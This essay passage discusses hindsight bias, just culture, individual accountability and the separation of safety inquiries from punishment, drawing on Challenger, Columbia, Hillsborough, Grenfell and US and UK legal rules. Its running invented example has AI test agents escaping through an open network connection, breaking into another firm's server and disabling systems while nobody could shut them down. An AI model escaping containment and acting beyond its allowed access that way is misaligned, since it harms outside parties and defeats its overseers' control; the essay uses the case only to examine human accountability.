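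The guessing experiment closely resembles the substitution test, in which people who know about an accident have to imagine how a colleague saw things beforehand. A bias of nine points would rarely make a clearly sensible decision look reckless, but it could easily affect a borderline case such as the team lead's. Fischhoff also found that the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more the report of it changed people's estimates. The bias may therefore be larger in accident investigations, since most serious accidents seemed unlikely at the time.

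Researchers have had mixed results when repeating the work. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. With 890 participants, they found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025), who also examined the role of depressive symptoms, did not find the effect. Seda's team concluded that the original experiment has low replicability.

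The wider evidence for hindsight bias is stronger than this one experiment. Roese and Vohs's review, *Hindsight bias* (2012), counts more than 800 papers on the bias, in settings that include medical diagnosis and labour disputes. It is reasonable to expect some hindsight bias in an accident inquiry, but nobody can apply Fischhoff's percentages to a real investigator.

Outcome bias can lead people to think worse of a decision because it ended badly, even when they know exactly what the risk was. It is separate from hindsight bias, which leads people to overestimate how foreseeable the harm was. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), a set of five studies with undergraduates. In the first, 20 students judged decisions such as a doctor's choice to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The students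 had all the information the doctor had, yet they rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when the patient died. In the later studies, students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such judgements, but outcomes still affected theirs.

These were small groups of students judging short stories, but employers have built the same bias into their rules. Marx describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses penalty points for medication errors. A nurse got up to 17 points for the type of error, the way the drug was given and the kind of drug, plus 5 if the patient was unharmed or 70 if the patient died. The worst possible error would therefore bring 22 points and a written warning if the patient was unharmed, while the mildest would bring 74 if the patient died, well over the 55 that could lead to dismissal for gross negligence.

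Marx thinks managers should respond to a reckless choice in the same way whether or not anyone was hurt. Every team lead at the invented company had waived the same check, so if managers would not discipline the others, they are punishing this one for what the agents did over the weekend. Managers could also describe the situation as it stood on Thursday to engineers at another firm, without the ending, and ask what they would have done. That would be a fairer substitution test than asking colleagues who have spent a week reading about the break-in.

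### When everyone has got used to the risk

Even people who don't know the outcome can misjudge a decision if they have got used to the risk. On a very cold morning in January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold back hot gas in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

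In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers and engineers mostly followed NASA's procedures each time they accepted the risk of flying. She rejects the explanation, which many people had accepted, that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Engineers first found damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981, although the design was supposed to prevent any. They studied it, decided that the seal still had a margin of safety, and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Through this process, which Vaughan calls the "normalization of deviance", managers and engineers were by 1986 regularly flying with a problem that would have alarmed them five years earlier.

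She explains the night before the launch similarly. The Thiokol engineers argued that cold made the seals more dangerous, but one flight in warm weather had also come back with signs of a leak. Their evidence looked weak by NASA's usual standards, so managers could reject it without feeling that they were gambling with the crew's lives.

If Vaughan is right, most of those managers would pass the substitution test, because other managers with the same experience at NASA would have made the same decision. Someone who favours just culture can accept this, because punishing one manager would not have changed what everyone at NASA had come to regard as normal, and the next manager would have read the reports the same way. But Vaughan's account also implies that peers are poor judges of a risk they have all learned to ignore. The managers also heard a direct warning on the last night, and an outsider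 could reasonably think this made them more culpable than people who had never heard one.

Marx describes the same thing in hospitals. Everyone agrees that a surgeon who doesn't scrub before an operation is reckless. Yet he estimates that doctors on their rounds clean their hands between patients only about half as often as they should, and hospitals do nothing about it. This looks reckless to outsiders, but hospital staff are used to it. He thinks an organisation can change which shortcuts count as reckless by declaring them so, if it then enforces the rule. If managers only send out a stern letter, staff will soon return to the shortcut.

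The AI company could announce that from Monday it will treat any waiver of the check as reckless, and give teams the two extra days. That would be fair to the next team lead, who would have had a warning, but it wouldn't justify punishing this one.

### Who draws the line

Dekker thinks the usual debate about where to draw the line overlooks the more important question of who gets to draw it. *Procedural justice for all?* (Woodlock, 2022) summarises an argument Dekker made with the philosopher Hugh Breakey. They call many just culture programmes "retributive" because managers using them look for the person responsible and assume the existing rules are legitimate. They want a fair procedure for deciding whether someone broke a rule, with protections for the accused and limits on who may decide.

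There is evidence that the severity of discipline depends on who judges the case. Woodlock describes a survey by Cromie and Bott (2016) of staff at six sites of an aircraft maintenance company. Respondents used just culture principles to judge culpability, but staff at North American sites proposed harsher discipline than those at European sites, and junior staff were more severe than experienced staff. Engineers and managers were more lenient than operational personnel, so an operational worker's peers may judge more harshly than managers would.

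The status of the accused also affects people's judgment. Marx's firm asked hospital staff about a nurse and a doctor who each failed to clean their hands, and found "radically different views" of what should happen to them. At the AI company, people might excuse in an executive what they would punish in an engineer, without noticing.

Terms such as "gross negligence" are open to interpretation. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a student thesis at Lund University, concludes that it is unrealistic to expect a common European understanding of where acceptable behaviour ends, although the whole EU works from a single legal text. Even some supporters of just culture are frustrated with the methods used to apply it. In *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), published by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, its head of safety, Tony Licu, complains that "we invent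 flow diagrams and substitution tests" for something that is really about treating people fairly.

Defenders of just culture can reply that after a serious incident someone will decide whether to dismiss the engineer, even if the company has refused to draw a line in advance. Without a policy, that person will probably be an anxious executive deciding in the week of the news coverage. Reason proposes negotiating the line beforehand and settling the grey cases one by one. EU law requires something similar. ETF's *Just culture declaration* (2018) notes that Article 16(11) obliges aviation organisations to adopt internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives. The Global Aviation Information Network argues that the negotiation is itself useful, because people who rarely meet have to agree on what they will punish and come to trust one another more.

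This reply answers part of Dekker's objection. Staff who helped write a policy have less reason to see it as imposed by managers, and a panel that includes engineers is harder for an executive to control. But a policy written in advance can't be both very clear and very fair. "We will discipline anyone who breaks a safety rule" is clear, but it would apply to the woman who labelled the tubes and to the 30 to 40 percent of aircraft maintenance staff who, according to research that Woodlock cites, regularly depart from official procedures. "We will discipline anyone who consciously ignores a serious risk" is much fairer, but an engineer can't be sure how a panel will apply it. This uncertainty matters little for most people if Reason's figure of 10 percent is anywhere near right. It matters most to the few whose conduct was borderline, and investigators often need their testimony more than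 anyone else's.

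## The case for holding people responsible

Just culture judges people mainly by what was in their minds when they acted, while another approach bases responsibility on the jobs they held. On this view, the team lead in the invented case took responsibility for a test and the executive for a schedule, so both must answer for what happened, however understandable their choices were. Answering for it can mean losing a job or facing charges, but it can also mean explaining the decision in public under one's own name.

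Supporters argue that penalties deter bad decisions, that people who are harmed deserve to know who was responsible, that an organisation loses public trust if it punishes nobody, and that a company can require honesty as a duty instead of offering protection in return for it. Someone could accept any one of these arguments without accepting the others.

### Why penalties might change decisions

The US Department of Justice's *Individual Accountability* gives deterrence as its first reason for pursuing individuals when a company breaks the law. If prosecutors fine only the company, its shareholders bear most of the cost, and the manager who took the risk may already have collected a bonus. A manager will find a personal penalty harder to ignore.

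Even Marx accepts that punishment can deter people who choose to take a risk, and safety decisions are choices. The team lead weighed a two-day check against a deadline. Missing the deadline would have hurt the lead, while an escape by the agents would mostly hurt another firm. A penalty for waiving the check gives the lead a personal reason to consider the risk to that firm.

Some people in the AI industry also rely on liability. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a proposal to slow AI development and pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*.

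Deterrence only works on people who see that they are taking a risk. A team lead who has watched a safety check produce false alarms for a year may see no danger and no chance of a penalty.

### Penalties for repeatedly ignoring a known rule

Even an organisation that investigates without blame may need to punish people who keep ignoring a rule they know. Wachter and Pronovost argued this in *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2009). Both doctors were prominent in the movement that had persuaded hospitals to stop blaming individuals. Claims Journal's *Preventing Medical Errors* (2009) quotes Pronovost as saying this approach had done a lot to encourage people to disclose errors. But unsafe practices had continued even after hospitals improved their systems and counselled their staff, so he wanted enforcement too.

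Robert Wachter explains the argument in The Health Care Blog's *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (2009). Like Marx, he complains that hospital staff often don't clean their hands. When he asks what hospitals are doing about it, he invariably hears that they are trying to fix the system, which he finds hard to believe in buildings with a gel dispenser every two feet. His own hospital would suspend him if he didn't sign his discharge paperwork, but would do nothing if he went five years without cleaning his hands.

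Wachter asked the airline captain Chesley Sullenberger what would happen to a pilot who refused to complete a pre-flight checklist. Sullenberger said the co-pilot would never agree to take off, and the airline would then fire the pilot. A reader of the blog pointed out that pilots who skip a checklist also risk their own lives, while doctors don't. The team lead is closer to the doctor, which strengthens the case for a penalty.

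Wachter and Pronovost call "no blame" a useful tool that is wrong for some "mature" safety practices, and they want penalties for people who repeatedly break reasonable rules. The waived check was too slow and unreliable to count as a reasonable rule. But suppose the company shortens the check to an hour, fixes the false alarms and explains why it matters, and one team lead still skips it three times. The company could hold another blameless review to find out what makes skipping the check attractive, but by then it would have good reason to take away that person's authority to approve tests.

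### What people who suffer harm deserve

In 1989, a crush at Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool football fans. AP (2026) recounts that the police made up a story blaming drunken, ticketless supporters. An inquest in 1991 ruled the deaths accidental, which the families refused to accept. In 2012 an inquiry exposed the police's mistakes and cover-up, and in 2016 a second inquest reached a verdict of unlawful killing. The jury found failings by the police, the ambulance service and the club that ran the stadium, and found that the fans' behaviour had not contributed. In 2025 the police watchdog concluded that 12 officers would have faced proceedings for gross misconduct if they had not already retired or died.

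Safer stadiums protect future crowds, but they leave the families without an account of who made the fatal decisions and who lied about them afterwards. Hillsborough also shows that when the people responsible avoid blame, the victims can be blamed instead. In the invented case, the firm whose server the agents reached could reasonably want to know who approved the test and to hear from that person, rather than only be assured that "the process" had failed.

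This argument supports punishment less clearly than it supports telling victims the truth, including the names of those responsible. Some victims want those people to lose their jobs, while others would be satisfied with a full account and an apology. A blameless postmortem might provide much of the account, but it would leave out who made the decisions.

### Why punishing nobody can cost an organisation its trust

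Wachter and Pronovost also worried that if the profession answered every failure with "no blame", regulators and legislators would conclude that doctors were protecting one another and would impose cruder rules of their own. They therefore thought that punishing a few clear cases would help doctors keep the no-blame approach for ordinary errors.

Governments are already taking more interest in AI companies. California has sued OpenAI. According to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026), the Justice Department explained in December 2026 how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI. These actions don't show that the companies were too lenient with their staff, because governments might have stepped in anyway.

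A prompt dismissal may reassure the public even if the company has dismissed the wrong person. Concern for trust therefore gives a company a reason to punish somebody, but not necessarily to find out who deserves it.

### Honesty as part of the job

Blameless reviews and just culture both treat an employee's account as something the company has to earn by offering protection. People who see honesty as a duty reject this. They would say that an engineer who works on isolated tests already owes the company an account of what happens in them, just as a treasurer owes an account of the money, so the company shouldn't have to offer anything in return.

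A company that takes this approach can still be lenient about the original mistake. It might give the engineer a warning for not reporting the open connection but dismiss them for lying about it later. An engineer who expects this has a good reason to tell the truth, as long as the company keeps its word and a lie is likely to be discovered.

A duty of honesty makes it riskier to hide documents or deny recorded events, such as the engineer's visit to the settings page, but investigators often cannot prove that someone lied about what they were thinking.

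### What blame can tell investigators

Blame can also help investigators see where to look. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) argues that public anger at an AI system contains information about what went wrong, even though the system can't be morally responsible.

One argument for holding people responsible starts from a 2023 lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who had died alleged that an algorithm had denied care that doctors had approved. They also alleged that the company knew 90 percent of the denials were wrong and counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made all the decisions and used the algorithm only as a guide.

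Killoran and Park sort complaints about AI systems into three groups:

- "Ignorance" covers complaints that nobody understands how the system reached its result, which suggest that the developer explained too little.
- "Diminished control" covers complaints from people who couldn't overrule the system, which suggest that the design took too much authority away from humans.
- "Condemnation" covers complaints that the system did something unacceptable, which suggest that the people who built or deployed it breached a moral or safety standard.

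Suppose the firm whose server the agents reached complains that its staff spent all weekend trying to find someone at the AI company who could stop the test. This complaint about control might lead investigators to discover that nobody on duty had the authority to shut the agents down, which none of the three insiders had mentioned.

This is a sensible way to use complaints, but Killoran and Park's opinion article doesn't test whether it leads investigators to the right cause. It may not, because people can misunderstand a system even when its developer has explained it well. Killoran and Park also warn that institutions can use talk of "autonomous decision-making" to excuse the people who designed and deployed a system. The AI company could do this by announcing that its agents had "gone rogue" and saying little about the waiver or the deadline.

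### Rewarding companies for identifying individuals

The US Justice Department tries to hold individuals responsible by offering their employers leniency. Under a September 2015 memo on corporate wrongdoing by Sally Yates, then the deputy attorney general, a company could get credit for cooperating only if it gave prosecutors all the relevant facts about the individuals involved, whatever their seniority. Prosecutors were to focus on individuals from the start. A settlement with the company would not protect those individuals, except in extraordinary circumstances.

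On 10 March 2026 the department adopted a policy that covers all corporate criminal cases except some antitrust matters. Mondaq's *U.S. DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy* says the policy replaces nearly all the department's earlier corporate enforcement policies and still emphasises individual accountability. The policy remained in force later that year, and according to National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement* (2026), the department's Fraud Division restated its core principles in a directive on 1 October.

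According to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026), prosecutors will not charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and promptly puts things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as especially serious misconduct. The company may still have to give up its gains and compensate victims. A company that narrowly misses these conditions can avoid prosecution through an agreement and have its fine reduced by 50 to 75 percent. For other companies, the reduction is at most 50 percent.

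In the invented case, probably no one committed a crime, since nobody meant the agents to reach the other firm. If the company still feared charges and wanted leniency, it would have to report the matter to the Justice Department before prosecutors found out. Telling only a regulator generally doesn't count. If the engineer had reported the matter internally and then gone to prosecutors before the company did, the company could still qualify by reporting it to the department within 120 days of the engineer's internal report.

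To cooperate fully, the company would have to hand over evidence as it found it, identify who provided each fact, and make staff available for interviews. It would also have to analyse the root cause and discipline the employees responsible. This could expose facts that a blameless review might leave out. For example, if an executive had twice refused to move the deadline, the company couldn't report only that "we decided to launch" and still claim full cooperation.

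But under these terms, a company would be explaining the incident and punishing people for it at the same time. If the engineer tells the company's lawyers, "I saw the connection and didn't report it," the company may have to pass on this statement and the engineer's name. The policy offers leniency only to companies, so the engineer's honesty could help the company avoid prosecution and leave the engineer facing discipline or charges. The engineer's own lawyer would probably advise saying as little as possible.

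### Making it a crime to obstruct an inquiry

The UK's Public Office (Accountability) Bill, often called the Hillsborough Law, would turn the duty of honesty into law. The House of Commons approved it unanimously in July 2026. UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* shows that it was still before the House of Lords on 26 November.

The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the version of the bill that left the Commons. Public authorities and officials would have to tell an inquiry if they thought their actions might be relevant to it. When the inquiry directed them to help, they would have to provide relevant information, draw attention to anything especially significant, and correct any errors or omissions, all without favouring their own position or anyone else's. A person could go to prison for up to two years for breaking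 this duty in order to impede an inquiry, or for failing to give the required help while being reckless about whether this would impede it.

The duty would also cover some private companies, including those that had health and safety responsibilities connected to an incident and those that significantly affected the public through work they did under a direct contract with a public authority. The ministry gives the example of a company that supplies defective software to a public authority, as in the Post Office Horizon scandal.

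The invented case would probably fall outside the bill as it stands. The duty applies to official inquiries and inquests, and a company's own review of a break-in at a private firm is neither. If the company was running the test under a contract with a British government department, the agents disabled a system that hospitals relied on, and a minister set up a public inquiry, the inquiry could direct the company to help. It would then also have to send a direction to the person in charge, usually the chief executive.

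The company would have to disclose, without being asked, that every team lead waived the same check. It couldn't hand over the waiver with the team lead's name on it while withholding the messages about the deadline. The chief executive would have to take all reasonable steps to ensure the company complied. The engineer and the team lead might not owe this duty personally, but a public inquiry can use other powers to call them as witnesses.

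Under this duty, the executive could go to prison for obstructing the inquiry, but not for setting a bad deadline. The inquiry could not rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. This makes the duty less threatening to someone who made an honest mistake than the American policy, which expects companies to discipline the employees responsible. But an employer or a prosecutor might still act on what a witness admitted. Witnesses would also keep their existing legal privileges, which in England generally include the right to refuse to give answers that could incriminate them, so the people whose conduct was worst might still be able to stay silent lawfully.

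### The incentive to name a convenient person

When a company can gain by naming individuals, it has a reason to choose people it is willing to lose. *Recent U.S. Department of Justice Memorandum Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing* (2015), a law firm's commentary in Global Compliance News, warned soon after the Yates memo that targeting individuals could have unintended consequences. The law firm Mintz quotes Leslie Caldwell, then a senior Justice Department official, as saying that internal investigations had to identify who had committed the crime, as well as address the company's liability. That is reasonable when someone has committed a crime, but dangerous when the harm came from several ordinary decisions, because the company then has a reason to blame just one of them.

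At the invented company, the obvious person to blame is the team lead, whose name is on the waiver, though the company could also blame the engineer. The executive may have set the deadline in an unrecorded conversation, and may help choose the lawyers who investigate. The team lead could be a scapegoat even if every fact the company reports about them is true. Prosecutors can withhold credit if they discover that the company has left out someone senior, but the company controls most of the evidence they would need to discover this.

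Supporters reply that rules can direct blame towards people with authority. The British bill does this by putting a duty on the person in charge. Wachter and Pronovost also focused on people at the top of the hierarchy. According to *Is it time to put no blame in the corner* in Today's Hospitalist, they were especially concerned with doctors who wilfully ignored the rules, whom hospitals were least willing to punish.

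The AI company could adopt a similar rule before anything goes wrong. Whoever has the power to approve a release would answer for every safety check that their teams waive, whether or not anyone told them. The executive, unlike the engineer, could have moved the deadline or assigned more people to the check. The rule would also correct a weakness in Marx's approach, under which managers are better off if nobody brings them bad news. It would give executives a reason to ask about waived checks.

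Some people will think it unfair to punish an executive for something they didn't know. The company also needs somebody willing to enforce the rule, such as an independent board member, since executives rarely discipline themselves. Even if the rule works, blame will still discourage testimony. The engineer and the team lead might speak more freely if they knew the blame would go to someone above them, but the executive would then have more reason to keep quiet about the deadline.

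## The case for separating the safety inquiry from punishment

People have the most reason to fear telling the truth when the person they tell can also punish them. Aviation and military investigators often deal with this by keeping the safety inquiry separate from decisions about punishment. An employer, a regulator or a court may still decide who was at fault, but must do so without using what people told the safety investigators. In the invented case of the open network connection, the engineer could give a safety investigator a full account on Monday. The company's managers would decide about discipline from the logs, the waiver and anything the engineer chose to tell them separately.

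People who disagree about punishment can still agree to keep it separate from the safety inquiry. Someone who wants the executive dismissed and someone who wants nobody dismissed both have reason to find out why the deadline seemed fixed. The separation also helps if investigators find in the logs on the fourth day that the engineer opened the connection on purpose, because the police can build their case from the logs while the safety investigators keep the engineer's statements confidential.

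### Prevention as the only purpose

Civil aviation has the most developed rules of this kind. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains them in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil flight. Paragraph 3.1, reproduced in *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, makes preventing accidents the "sole objective" of an investigation and adds that its purpose is not "to apportion blame or liability".

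This affects what investigators look for. A prosecutor would care about the confusing settings page mainly as a possible excuse for the engineer. A safety investigator could put it at the top of the report, although nobody broke a rule by designing it.

But an inquiry's good intentions do little for a witness if other people can use its findings for a different purpose. Richard Millett, the lead lawyer for the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which investigated a 2017 fire that killed 72 people in a London block of flats, made this point in his closing statement. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a British public inquiry cannot rule on liability, but it should not limit its work because others are likely to infer liability from the facts it finds. Witnesses therefore also need to know how others may use their answers.

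### Protecting testimony, and the test that can lift the protection

Under paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13, a country that investigates an accident must not release certain records, including all statements that investigators take from people, for any purpose other than the investigation. In an older wording of the paragraph, the only exception is when the country's judicial authorities decide that disclosure outweighs the harm it may do to this and future investigations.

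Under the balancing test, a judge would weigh what the engineer's statement adds to the logs against the risk that releasing it would make engineers elsewhere stop talking to investigators. The judge can read the statement to assess its value, but can only guess how many engineers would stop talking.

ICAO never meant the protection to be absolute. In slides on the aviation safety website SKYbrary (2020), it tells countries to designate an authority to carry out the test and explains that the test is not meant to prevent the administration of justice. ICAO guidance on safety information contains the same principle.

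Canadian law has similar protections. Witnesses' statements and identities are privileged so that people can speak openly "without fear of reprisal", according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2018). Cockpit recordings are also privileged, but courts can order their release. According to Canadian Lawyer's *In ruling on disclosure of airplane cockpit voice recordings*, the Supreme Court of Canada voted seven to two in 2022 to uphold an order releasing a recording to the parties in a civil lawsuit. The judge who made the order had listened to the recording in private and found it reliable, relevant and necessary to resolve the dispute. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a similar order by an Ontario court in 2009, and a 2008 case in which a British Columbia court compelled an accident investigator to testify.

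A judge may be more willing to release a cockpit recording than an interview, because witnesses can stop talking if their interviews are released, while the recorder keeps running regardless. Even so, an investigator under a balancing test can honestly tell a witness only that release is unlikely. Kenneth Quinn, an aviation lawyer, thinks this is right. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes him as saying, "We're not going to have immunity nor should we."

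### Keeping accident reports out of damages suits

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents and determines their probable cause. A passenger suing an airline cannot show that finding to a jury. Under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, no part of a Board report on an accident "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" that results from a matter in the report. Without this rule, every company involved in a crash would have a reason to treat the safety investigation as the start of the lawsuit.

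The rule doesn't apply to criminal cases. The NTSB's regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, applies it only to reports that contain the Board's own determinations, such as probable cause. Litigants can generally use its investigators' factual reports, but courts still have to decide which kind of report they have. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible. The court struck the report anyway, along with the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

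If a similar rule covered AI incidents, the firm whose server the agents reached could sue the AI company but could not show the jury an official finding that the waiver caused the break-in. The firm could still obtain the waiver itself and question the team lead under oath.

### Waiving the penalty for people who report early

Annex 13 and the NTSB rule apply once an investigation has begun. The Aviation Safety Reporting System encourages people to report errors that have not yet caused an accident. According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a page from a US pilots' association, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the system after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash found that people in aviation were not sharing information.

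The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so it doesn't collect safety reports itself. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send them to NASA, a third party (FAA, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 2021). NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still rule that the pilot broke a regulation, but it waives the penalty (law firm Shackelford, *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*).

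The waiver has four conditions, which NASA sets out in more technical language:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that the person lacked the competence to hold a licence.
- The authorities had not found the person guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days.

NASA does not keep reports of accidents or crimes confidential. It forwards them to the relevant authorities with the name of the person who made the report. Other countries have created their own protections for people who report, including Denmark in a 2001 law.

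On Thursday, the engineer could have used a scheme like this to tell an outside body about the open connection without having to complain to the team. By Monday, the agents had broken into another firm, and the engineer would probably have been too late to qualify. The team lead would not have qualified because the waiver was deliberate. The scheme brings in reports of small errors, but it offers little to the people investigators most need to hear from after a disaster.

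### Immunity from prosecution and immunity for one's words

Witnesses who fear criminal charges need stronger protection, which can take several forms. Suppose the team lead tells an official inquiry, "I knew the waiver was risky, and I said so in a message to the executive."

- With transactional immunity, prosecutors cannot charge the team lead over the waiver at all, whatever other evidence they have.
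- With use immunity, prosecutors can charge the team lead but cannot use that answer as evidence. They can go and look for the message.
- With derivative-use immunity as well, prosecutors cannot use the message against the team lead if the answer led them to it. They could use it if they had found it independently, for example by copying the company's messages before the lead testified.

Immunity for a person's words normally protects only the speaker, so prosecutors could use the team lead's answer against the executive.

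The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to incriminate themselves. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government can compel them to testify anyway if it grants them use and derivative-use immunity. If prosecutors later charge a witness who testified this way, they must prove that all their evidence came from sources independent of the testimony.

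This can be very hard to prove, as prosecutors discovered with Oliver North. North had worked at the White House on secret arms sales to Iran, and some of the profits went to rebels in Nicaragua. In 1987 Congress compelled him to testify under this kind of immunity, and millions of people watched on television. The prosecutors had prepared by sealing the evidence they had already gathered, and they tried to avoid hearing what he said. In 1989 a jury convicted him on three charges.

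In *United States v. North* (1990), an appeals court set the convictions aside because, although the prosecutors had avoided the broadcasts, their witnesses might have watched them and shaped their evidence around what they heard. The court wanted the trial judge to check this witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. In 1991 a key witness, North's former superior Robert McFarlane, said that North's testimony had affected his own, and the prosecutors dropped the case.

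Congress got North's account, but prosecutors lost his conviction as a result. Televising the testimony made the damage to the prosecution worse. If North had testified in private and nobody had leaked what he said, his testimony could not have influenced the trial witnesses. A safety inquiry that keeps its interviews secret therefore does less damage to a later prosecution, but the public has to take more of its findings on trust.

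### The Columbia board's promise of secrecy

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart over the United States on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, led the investigation. In *Lessons from Columbia*, a participant interviewed by Hofacker (2023) recalled that Gehman raised the question of witness confidentiality on an early flight to the investigation sites. The participant said that military investigators offered confidentiality and civilian investigators did not.

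Gehman's board chose the military approach. SpaceNews' *Agreement Reached With Gehman Board* (2003) reproduces a letter in which he explained to Congress that NASA's long-standing procedures allowed safety investigators to treat witnesses' statements as privileged. The board promised each witness this privilege to get "full, frank, and timely information".

To keep the promise, Gehman insisted on putting the board's five civilian members on NASA's payroll so that government secrecy rules would cover the testimony, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. He said engineers would not testify otherwise. Members of the House subcommittee that oversees NASA objected that this undermined the board's independence. They had a point, since NASA was now paying members of the board investigating it.

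Gehman planned for investigators to use witnesses' confidential accounts to find evidence that they could publish. If someone told the board in confidence that a meeting had been a sham, he said in Spaceflight Now's *No 'privileged' testimony or transcripts to be made public* (2003), "we will corroborate that, which will see the light of day". Prosecutors in the North case, by contrast, had to prove that they had not used protected testimony to find evidence.

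Congress still wanted the testimony. According to SpaceRef's record of a Senate hearing, Senator Hollings pressed Gehman to admit that he had given witnesses confidentiality agreements. In the House, Representative Bart Gordon demanded to see everything. According to SpaceNews, Gehman first told senior members of the House Science Committee that he would share information from the interviews, then wrote that he would not. In May, the board told CNN (2003) that it could provide a "deep and rich review" of NASA only if it guaranteed confidentiality.

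Congress and the board reached a compromise in June. *Nasa Lets Congress See Secret Interviews* (Spear, Shaw and Leusner, 2003) reported that a handful of members of Congress and up to 16 staff could read transcripts of about 225 interviews and take notes, but could not copy the transcripts or make the witnesses' names public. This let Congress check the board's work, but it also let politicians read the testimony of witnesses who had expected only safety investigators to hear it.

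The board's report, published in August 2003, found that foam from the fuel tank had damaged the shuttle's wing at launch, and that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam had. It described how engineers had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit and managers had not obtained them. The promise was supposed to make this sort of explanation possible. But emails recorded some of the same events, and outsiders can't tell how much the board would have missed without the interviews, because the interviews are secret.

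### The Grenfell undertaking

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry faced a harder version of the problem, because it questioned witnesses in public while the police were investigating possible manslaughter. Its second phase, which began in January 2020, examined how flammable cladding came to be installed on the building during a refurbishment. In the first week, lawyers for several of those involved asked for a guarantee that prosecutors would not use their clients' answers against them. Without one, many witnesses were likely to invoke their right not to incriminate themselves.

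Millett advised the inquiry's chair, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, to support the request. "Without it you will not get to the truth," he said, according to The Independent's *Grenfell Tower inquiry*. The panel agreed because it wanted to explore the witnesses' "states of mind and the reasons for their actions" and thought that many would find it too hard to admit shortcomings while facing possible prosecution.

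The Attorney General, Suella Braverman, gave the undertaking in February 2020. The Attorney General's Office's *Factsheet on the Attorney General's undertaking to The Grenfell Tower Inquiry* explains that it covered only individuals' oral evidence in the three parts of the inquiry that dealt with the refurbishment and related questions. Prosecutors could not use those answers against the person who gave them. Local Government Lawyer's *Attorney General gives undertaking to Grenfell Tower Inquiry on oral evidence* adds that they could not use them in deciding whether to charge that person either. Prosecutors could still use every document, and they could use one witness's answers against another. They could also prosecute witnesses for lying to the inquiry.

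The undertaking did not at first cover companies. Some then said they would refuse to answer too, and Braverman extended the undertaking to them, according to the *Grenfell Undertaking Extension Factsheet* from the Attorney General's Office.

Many survivors and bereaved families were angry. Michael Mansfield, who represented one group, called the firms' request "abhorrent" and accused them of dictating the terms on which they would help. Stephanie Barwise, for another group, said the timing had "all the hallmarks of sabotage". The firms had had almost two years to ask. But Apps reported in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week two* that Barwise's clients disagreed among themselves about the undertaking itself, and that she took a neutral position on it.

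The BBC's *Grenfell Tower fire* reports that the survivors' group Grenfell United called the decision a "sad day". The group said the search for the truth "must not come at the expense of justice and prosecutions", and that it would settle for nothing less than criminal prosecutions. Matt Wrack, the leader of the firefighters' union, thought firefighters who had given evidence would be appalled.

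Lawyers disagreed about how the undertaking would affect a later trial. Apps explains that it might help prosecutors, because witnesses who have to answer reveal their defences early, which lets prosecutors judge more confidently whether a case will succeed. But defence lawyers might argue, much as North's lawyers had, that the prosecution was relying on knowledge it should not have. One experienced barrister told Apps that making that argument was "certainly what I would do". Apps also doubts that witnesses would have refused many questions without the undertaking, since a refusal sounds like an admission of guilt.

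Two witnesses, Roper and Hayes, told the inquiry that the insulation maker Celotex had rigged a fire test in 2014 by putting fire-resistant material in strategic places. Celotex admits that this happened. Nobody knows whether Roper and Hayes would have said as much without the promise.

The companies were less forthcoming. In his closing statement in November 2022, Millett said that many participants had used the inquiry to "minimise their own exposure to legal liability", according to BBC's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry*. Arconic, which made the cladding panels, and Rydon, the main contractor, presented themselves as blameless. The undertaking gave them little reason to admit fault, because it applied only to criminal proceedings and an admission could still have cost them a great deal in a civil suit.

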